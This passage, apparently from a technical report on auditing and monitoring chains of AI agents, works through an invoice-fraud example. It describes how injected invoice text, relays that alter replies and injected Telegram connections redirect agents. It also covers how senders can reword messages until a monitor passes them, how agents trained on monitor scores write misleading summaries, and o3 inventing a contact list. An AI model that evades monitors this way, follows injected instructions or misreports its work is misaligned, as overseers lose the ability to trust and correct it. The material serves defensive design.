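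A few tests of trace auditors include harmless runs. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that its auditor caught every attack in two simulated multi-agent systems and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. This is encouraging, but an auditor that wrongly flags 14% of harmless runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms in 20 runs.

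OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests how low a false-alarm rate routine use requires. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company's monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced at least 100,000 alerts.

### What an auditor can do with sealed payloads

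If B receives the invoice already encrypted for C, B can sign and hash the ciphertext as easily as the text. An auditor without the key can still tell who sent what to whom, in which order, and whether anyone changed it. The receivers' checks would work as before, so four of the 13 attacks would still leave evidence. Sending a task back and forth might also show in the envelopes, because it raised the average number of hops with GPT-6.1 Sol from about 3 to about 36. But an auditor that can't read the messages can't recognise a false answer or a request for another agent's stored tasks.

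The signed hash becomes useful again if somebody later reveals the text. In a dispute, C's operator could hand over the decrypted invoice. The auditor could then encrypt it with the same key and random number and compare the result with the ciphertext B signed. Alternatively, the sender could put a hash of the original text in the envelope. The sender should mix a secret random number into the text before hashing it, because otherwise a program could work out an eight-digit account number by hashing all 100 million possibilities and comparing the results.

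The company may also have to delete the invoice later. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that keeps its hashes when the operator erases the encrypted payloads, so the links between records can still be checked.

A company that holds the only copy of a log and signs every entry itself can rewrite an entry and recompute all the later hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about logs that an operator runs within its own systems, and proposes recording selected hashes on a blockchain outside the operator's control. Such a hash proves that a record existed and has not changed, but not who wrote it or whether they had permission.

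When a chain spans several companies, both the sender and the receiver should sign each handover. If a system required only B's signature, a thief who stole B's key could forge a record in which A asked B for a payment, and the system would accept it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends also requiring A's signature when the agents belong to different organisations, and considers simpler linked records enough within a single organisation. The Verified Execution Trace has this protection because A signs the message that names B as receiver.

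Records like these are still uncommon. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found few reports of tamper-protected traces. They also distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it. An investigator could learn from the invoice trace that C took the account number from the file, but would need to check the supplier records to see whether the number was right.

### Replies altered on the way from the model

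A signed trace can also be wrong about what an agent's own model decided. Many agents reach their model through a third-party relay, which the user chooses because it is cheaper or gets around regional restrictions. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of the 25 popular agent applications it examined allow such relays. The relay decrypts each message to decide where to send it, so it can also change the model's reply before the agent receives it.

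Suppose C's model replies with an instruction to pay the account in the supplier records, but the relay changes the account number in that reply. C's program cannot detect the change, so it makes the payment and signs an accurate record of it, and an auditor would blame C.

Safety training doesn't help, because a relay alters the reply after the model has written it. Across five models, altering a single field redirected the agent in 89.1% of the tasks on one benchmark. CaMeL, a defense that trusts its planner's replies, let about half of such attacks through in another test. An earlier study, which Luo and colleagues cite, found that nine of 428 relays inserted code into replies, so the danger is real.

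One proposed remedy is for the model provider to sign the parts of the reply that determine what the agent does, such as the name of the tool and its inputs. A small program on the user's side checks the signature before the agent acts. The relay can still read the fields it needs for routing. Honest relays often rearrange a reply's formatting, so signing the entire reply would cause false rejections. The provider instead signs a standardised version of the action.

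The user's program must know in advance that the provider signs its replies, or the relay could remove the signature. With that precaution, a dishonest relay can only pass on the genuine action or refuse to deliver it. In tests, the system rejected every altered reply and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. But the system needs the provider's cooperation, and the signature proves only where the action came from. If C's model itself took the false account number from the invoice, the provider would sign a payment to the attacker.

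### Checking B's checks instead of C's work

The company that runs A may have no contract with the company that runs C, and the company that runs B may not want to reveal which other companies it uses. Tomašev and colleagues propose transitive monitoring for such cases. B monitors C, writes a summary of C's performance, signs it and sends it to A with its own status report. In their example, the summary reports the subtask's completion, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A monitors how well B monitors C instead of monitoring C directly.

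When B delivers the finished work, A checks what B did and then uses C's signed statements to check whether B verified C's part properly. Responsibility follows the contracts, so if C's mistake costs A money, A claims it from B, and B claims it from C. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority.

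This arrangement spares A a lot of work, but A has to trust several things it can't see:

- B checked what matters. "Payment completed" can be true when the money has gone to a stranger.
- B reported honestly, including about faults that would cost B money.
- B's evidence about C is genuine, and nobody has stolen either agent's key.
- Whoever certified B's monitoring did it well, and B has not changed since.

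A can delegate any of these checks, but A still decides whether to trust whoever does them. *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same argument about those who rely on checks of digital credentials.

Secure hardware helps with only part of this. It can produce an attestation, which is evidence that a particular program is running unmodified, but current systems mostly do this between two parties. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) treats longer chains as an open problem, such as when the user may trust C if A has verified B and B has verified C. The answer depends on what each attestation certifies and whether B has the authority to vouch for others.

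Errors also add up along the chain. If each signed report is wrong with probability $e$, and A relies on $n$ of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1-(1-e)^n \;\le\; ne,$$

where the left side assumes independent errors and the right side is a ceiling that holds without that assumption. With four reports and an error rate of 5%, the chance is about 18.5% for independent errors and never more than 20%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured $e$ for agents that report on one another.

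The error rate may grow with the length of the chain. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that an agent that works for approval checks its work against what it thinks the agent above will accept, rather than against the task. Each layer adds its own misjudgement, and the agents above can't detect this from an approval, because they have to take it on trust. If C reports to B and B reports to A, a written record of C's reasons would let A read them without relying on B's opinion. This reduces A's dependence on B only if the record is intact and A can check its claims. Signing the record addresses whether it is intact, but doesn't help A check the claims.

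An agent can also invent a reason to please the reader. Lumbroso cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The paper therefore proposes that every important decision come with the condition that would have reversed it. C might write that it paid because the account number matched the supplier records, and that it would have stopped if the numbers had differed.

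An auditor can test such a claim in two steps. First, a reader who has only the record predicts what C would do if the numbers differed. Then the auditor runs the same version of C's model twice on the original instructions, once with the supplier records unchanged and once with a different number in them. If C pays both times, its stated reason may not have affected its decision, though missing context or unstable behaviour could also explain the result. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of ordinary failures, supplies each trace with an environment for repeating the run, which makes such tests practical for developers.

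Lumbroso offers examples and an argument but no controlled experiment, so we don't know how often C's stated reasons would pass. The test also requires C's operator to keep the original instructions and let someone outside the firm read them and rerun the model.

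## Where to place monitors and who can read for them

An audit of the invoice chain begins after the payment has been made. To stop the payment, a monitor has to detect something suspicious before C acts, so its position in the chain matters. The table compares five positions. A gateway is a program that all messages between the agents must pass through, and a model provider is the company that runs an agent's language model.

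| Position | Has in view | Misses | Delay and cost | Whose privacy it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | the user's request, and A's plan if there is one | the invoice, and anything later agents fetch or write | one short check | the user's |
| Every hop | each message, unless it is sealed | connections between messages, unless the monitors share a memory | one check per hop, so delays add up | everyone whose data passes along the chain |
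| Shared gateway | all messages between the agents | sealed payloads and other channels | one check per message, plus memory; a breakdown stops every agent | the same people, with their data in one place |
| Acting agent | the opened payload and the exact action | earlier steps, unless their record comes with the task | one check just before the action | the people named in that payload |
| Model provider | everything its own models read and write | content that code forwards unread, other providers' models, the company's records | about 1% extra computation in one current system | all of its customers' |

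A check at the start takes little effort and can prevent a lot of wasted work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study by Barrak of agents that plan, carry out and criticise a task. In that study, a flawed plan in the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors that reached them. But "pay this supplier's invoice" is a reasonable request, so a monitor at the start would have missed the fraud.

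With a monitor at every hop, one would read the false line as it passed from B to C, but there would be more false alarms, and monitors built on similar models tend to miss the same things. A gateway is the best place to notice a task split across several requests, such as the two requests for staff lists, but it is also the best place for an intruder to steal data.

What a provider can see depends on what its models read. If B's program forwards the invoice without B's model opening it, B's provider never receives the text. C's provider receives the text but has no supplier records to compare it with.

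### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that a network can't completely provide some functions by itself, because only the programs at the two ends know what a correct result is. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. Each link can check that it delivered the data correctly, but a faulty disk or memory chip can still damage the file between links. The receiving program therefore has to check the finished copy against the original's checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents.

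"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The checksums on the links didn't reveal this because the fault was inside the gateway. Programmers had assumed the network was reliable, and some had to correct damaged source code by hand from old printouts.

The invoice chain has a similar problem. Monitors on the hops can confirm that nobody changed the file on the way and that it contains nothing obviously suspicious. But to tell whether the payment is right, the company has to compare the invoice, the supplier records and the payment order, and it can do that only where C pays. This favours a check at the acting agent, which can't be content-blind because it has to read the account number and the amount.

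The comparison with file copying is imperfect because a checksum either matches or doesn't, while a payment can be wrong in ways that nobody has defined. There are also objections to relying on the last agent.

One problem is that a check at the end comes late. By then the chain has done all the earlier work, and B may already have sent the invoice to someone who shouldn't have it. A check on the payment can't undo that leak. For leaks, any point where data leaves the company counts as the end, so B needs a check there too. Saltzer, Reed and Clark also accepted partial checks along the way when they save work, as long as nobody mistakes them for the final check.

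A late check also leaves people little time to react. The Australian report includes the option of a clearance period, when the user can cancel a transaction before it takes effect. Tomašev and colleagues point out that irreversible tasks, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, need stricter limits than reversible ones. The company could hold large payments for an hour and let C draft emails freely.

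C may also be compromised. The false line reaches C's model, so it could mislead a check that asks the same model whether the payment looks right. Running the check in a separate program between the model and the payment tool avoids this. The original argument by Saltzer, Reed and Clark doesn't require trusting the ends with everything either. They noted that encryption by the programs at the ends can't stop a misbehaving program from deliberately sending out secrets, and suggested that the system also encrypt everything automatically as it enters the network.

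Finally, C may not have the user's original request. It may receive "pay the attached invoice" when the user only asked for a summary of the invoices. Reid and colleagues list two controls that would help: checking the system's final output against the user's original task, and confirming authority again at each privileged action. Both need the original task to reach C's checking program intact, for example in a signed trace. If an outside firm runs C, that firm learns what the user asked for. The company can reduce this disclosure by sending only the relevant fields, such as the supplier, the permitted action and the maximum amount.

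### What a monitor costs to run

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers looked for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output, and together they added 23.7% to the computation. This is the source of the often-quoted figure of more than 20% extra computation for monitoring a large model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the replacement adds roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

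*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the versions in between. The relative compute figures below follow from the ratios it reports. A "serious weakness" here means an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
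| Separate monitors for input and output | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One monitor that reads both together | about 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| A small monitor, then a larger one for what it flags | about 28 | 5 | 569,000 |
| A probe, then a probe and a larger monitor for what it flags | under 4 | 1 | 198,000 |

With so few weaknesses found, the differences between the last three systems could be due to chance, but their improvement over the first is more convincing. An attacker can have a model write its answer in code words that only make sense alongside the request, and monitors that check the request and answer separately miss this. A monitor on the hop from C back to B would also do better if it could read both B's request and C's reply.

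The savings come from using the expensive monitor only when a cheaper one finds something suspicious. If the cheap monitor costs $c_1$ per message, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one passes on a share $q$ of messages, the average cost is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

In the two-model version, the small monitor cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore about $0.43\,c_2$, where $c_2$ is the large monitor's cost, and the small monitor accounted for 77% of that average. Making the large monitor more efficient would have saved little more, so the next step was to replace the small one.

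The replacement is a probe, a simple formula applied to the hidden states that the main model computes anyway. For a token with hidden state $x$, a linear probe calculates

$$w \cdot x + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A high score suggests harmful content. Since the model has already done the hard part, this costs almost nothing.

Google DeepMind has had similar results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using a second, comparably capable model to check every exchange could double running costs. The paper's best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars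 are wide. Google now uses probes in its public Gemini products.

Probes had trouble with long documents, which matters for a chain that carries contracts. If a probe averages its scores over a 20,000-token bundle, a malicious 20-token line gets only 0.1% of the weight. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short passages. None of their methods helped much against attackers who adapt to the probe.

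Only whoever runs the model can use a probe, because nobody else has access to the hidden states. A company that rents its models has to pay for a second model to read the text, but it can reduce the cost by filtering with ordinary code first. For example, the code could compare the account number on each invoice with the supplier records and send only mismatches to the second model. Under the earlier assumptions, 0.1% of invoices are fraudulent, and the account number differs on all of those and on 1% of honest ones, so the model reads about 110 of every 10,000 invoices. At 6 cents for each 20,000-token bundle, that costs $6.60, compared with $600 for reading them all.

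The 1% figure applies only to Anthropic's classifiers, which look for a narrow range of dangerous requests that doesn't include false account numbers. Monitoring what agents do appears to take more computing power. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. OpenAI describes the computing power this requires as significant.

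Monitoring also requires resources outside the model. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would face impractical storage and processing costs. Someone also has to review the alerts, and the paper cites a 71% burnout rate among cybersecurity staff who do this work.

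They recommend monitoring according to risk, and mention that network engineers often log only one packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate can reveal a pattern in heavy traffic, but it would miss a single altered invoice 99.9% of the time. Checking every payment order and sampling the rest makes more sense for the invoice chain.

### Messages outside the monitored channels

All five positions depend on the agents using channels that somebody watches. If the agents in the invoice chain could also write to an unapproved message board, a monitor that covered only the intended channels would miss everything they posted there.

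Attackers can also move an agent to a different channel. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent set up a new Telegram connection, through which it then accepted messages from the attacker's bot. The Australian report's options for preventing this include a list of permitted services and a rule that agents treat any address from an outsider as text, not as a place to connect to.

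Agents can influence each other through shared files, which a list of permitted services doesn't cover. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it while people told them it wasn't real.

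A monitor that read only messages could miss how the empty file sustained this belief. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. For the invoice chain, this would mean logging changes to the folder as well as messages between agents. The log could also show whether the false line was in the file before B fetched it.

### Giving someone else the right to read

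If the company seals the invoice for C, it can still let a monitor read the file without letting every relay read it.

#### A readable copy for the operator

The simplest way is to give the monitor its own key. The sender encrypts the invoice $m$ once with a random key $K$, then encrypts that key separately for C and for the monitor:

$$c = \mathrm{Enc}_K(m), \qquad k_C = \mathrm{Enc}_C(K), \qquad k_M = \mathrm{Enc}_M(K).$$

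B forwards all three but can't open any of them. The extra key adds very little to the message's size, and encrypted email has worked this way for decades. The main running cost is having the monitor read the messages.

C and the monitor open the same ciphertext, so this also avoids a weakness in the readable copy proposed for Codex, which could differ from the real instruction. But the cipher has to guarantee that a ciphertext can't open to different texts under different keys. Some common ciphers, including AES-GCM, don't guarantee this, so a dishonest sender could give C and the monitor different keys and show them different invoices.

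A second key gives the operator access, but doesn't prove that anyone used it to check the file. It also gives an intruder another place to steal the contents from. Reid and colleagues describe a way to limit this risk. Agents handle placeholders such as "customer number", and a separate program inserts the real values at the end. A monitor can then read the whole message without seeing any private details. It can't compare account numbers, though, so the program that holds the real values would have to do that.

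#### A monitor in secure hardware

Suppose the sender doesn't trust the monitor's operator either. Some processors can isolate a program's memory even from whoever controls the machine, and can produce an attestation of what program is running. A monitor could use it as follows:

1. The company publishes a hash of the approved monitor, including its model and its rules.
2. The hardware signs a fresh statement containing the hash of the program it is running.
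3. The sender's program compares the hashes and, if they match, releases the key to the invoice.
4. The monitor opens and checks the invoice inside the protected memory.
5. It signs a verdict that includes a hash of the sealed file. B forwards the verdict with the file, and C rejects any file without a matching verdict.

The attestation supports the claim that the approved program made the decision, as long as the hardware is sound and the program protects its signing key. It doesn't show that the program makes good decisions. A prompt injection in the invoice could mislead an attested model as easily as an ordinary one, and the attestation would still be valid.

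The protection also ends at the boundary of the secure hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* warns that protecting a model doesn't automatically protect its memory services, its tools or the connection between ordinary processors and graphics chips. Our monitor needs the supplier records, so the company would have to protect them and their delivery too. Timing and other side effects can still reveal something about the contents.

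The survey cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisations already used secure hardware in production and another 57% said they were testing it. Those figures cover all uses of the hardware, few of which are likely to be monitors for chains of agents. The survey finds no widely established framework that covers agents from end to end, and lists the performance overhead of running large models on this hardware as an open problem.

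A monitor could instead compute on the encrypted file without decrypting it, which requires no trusted hardware. This currently takes 100 to 10,000 times as many computing resources as ordinary computation. If the price rose in proportion, a 6-cent reading of the invoice and its attachments would cost between $6 and $600.

#### A proof that the check took place

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose the envelope contains a hash $h$ of the invoice $m$, mixed with a secret random number $s$. The sender runs an agreed monitor $M$ and proves that it knows some $m$ and $s$ for which

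$$H(m,s)=h \quad\text{and}\quad M(m)=\text{“safe”}.$$

B can verify the proof without reading the invoice. C opens the file and recomputes the hash with $s$ to confirm that it is the invoice the monitor checked. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trusting a chip maker.

Proofs for large models are slow. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes. Newer methods may be faster, but such proofs are still a research technique and far from routine use on every message. A proof that an account number appears on an approved list needs far less computation and would catch the fraud.

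The sender has to run the monitor to produce a proof about a model's judgement, so a dishonest sender can keep rewording a message in private until the monitor classifies it as safe. A monitor in secure hardware could limit the number of attempts and report repeated failures. A fixed rule about account numbers doesn't have this weakness, because rewording the invoice won't put the attacker's account on the list.

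### When the summary and the payload disagree

Reviewers often don't need, or shouldn't have, the full payload. Reid and colleagues suggest wrapping each handover in a readable form that states the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context, so that an overseer can follow the work "without inspecting payloads directly". They offer this as an option and say explicitly that they aren't prescribing controls, since the right choice depends on the risk and the cost.

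B hasn't opened the invoice, so it can only fill in the form with what A said. B would write "pay this supplier's invoice" and the overseer would approve it, even though the file contained instructions for C to pay a stranger. An agent that has read the payload can write a better summary, but Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's readable justification may not match its actual reasoning.

If C follows a payload that doesn't match the summary, it does something the overseer never approved. If it follows the summary instead, it may be acting on an outdated or mistaken description. For a payment, C's program should compare the two, and stop and ask the user if they differ.

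The company can avoid many mismatches by making the form binding, so that the payment tool accepts only the fields the overseer approved. In the Australian report's example, a travel assistant sends a booking agent a free-text request for flights to Sydney but omits the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses wrongly. With a fixed form, the booking agent would see the empty field, stop and ask. Fixed forms work for bookings and payments, but an instruction to review a contract won't fit into a few fields.

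For such tasks, a separate monitor could read the payload and check that the summary is fair. This saves the human reviewer's time but not the cost of reading. The company could instead check a random sample. If it opens a share $s$ of payloads and an agent writes $k$ false summaries, the chance of opening at least one of those payloads is

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

If a monitor opens a random 5% of payloads, it has a 64% chance of opening at least one of 20 that an agent has misdescribed. It has only a 5% chance of opening the payload in a single fraudulent handover, so sampling is a poor defence against one large theft.

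A mismatch can arise without anyone lying, because two companies can use the same form and still mean different things by "deadline" or "authorised". The Australian report therefore suggests that companies agree on definitions, and that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed form before they commit to a transaction.

The report also distinguishes systems by who can impose such rules. A company that runs every agent can require readable handovers throughout. When companies share a platform, each sees only its own agents, so they can agree on common forms, signed logs and joint monitoring. On the open internet, nobody can enforce an agreement, so the report advises treating every unfamiliar agent as untrusted. Joint monitoring requires companies to share some information about what their agents are doing, but none of these measures requires them to open their agents to one another completely.

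Readable handovers can also get worse if developers train agents on the monitor's scores. The agents may then learn to write summaries that pass, whatever the payload contains. Reid and colleagues advise keeping those scores out of training. They also suggest testing human overseers by putting known errors in the approval queue. In the invoice chain, the company could plant a summary that doesn't match its file and see whether anyone asks to open the file.
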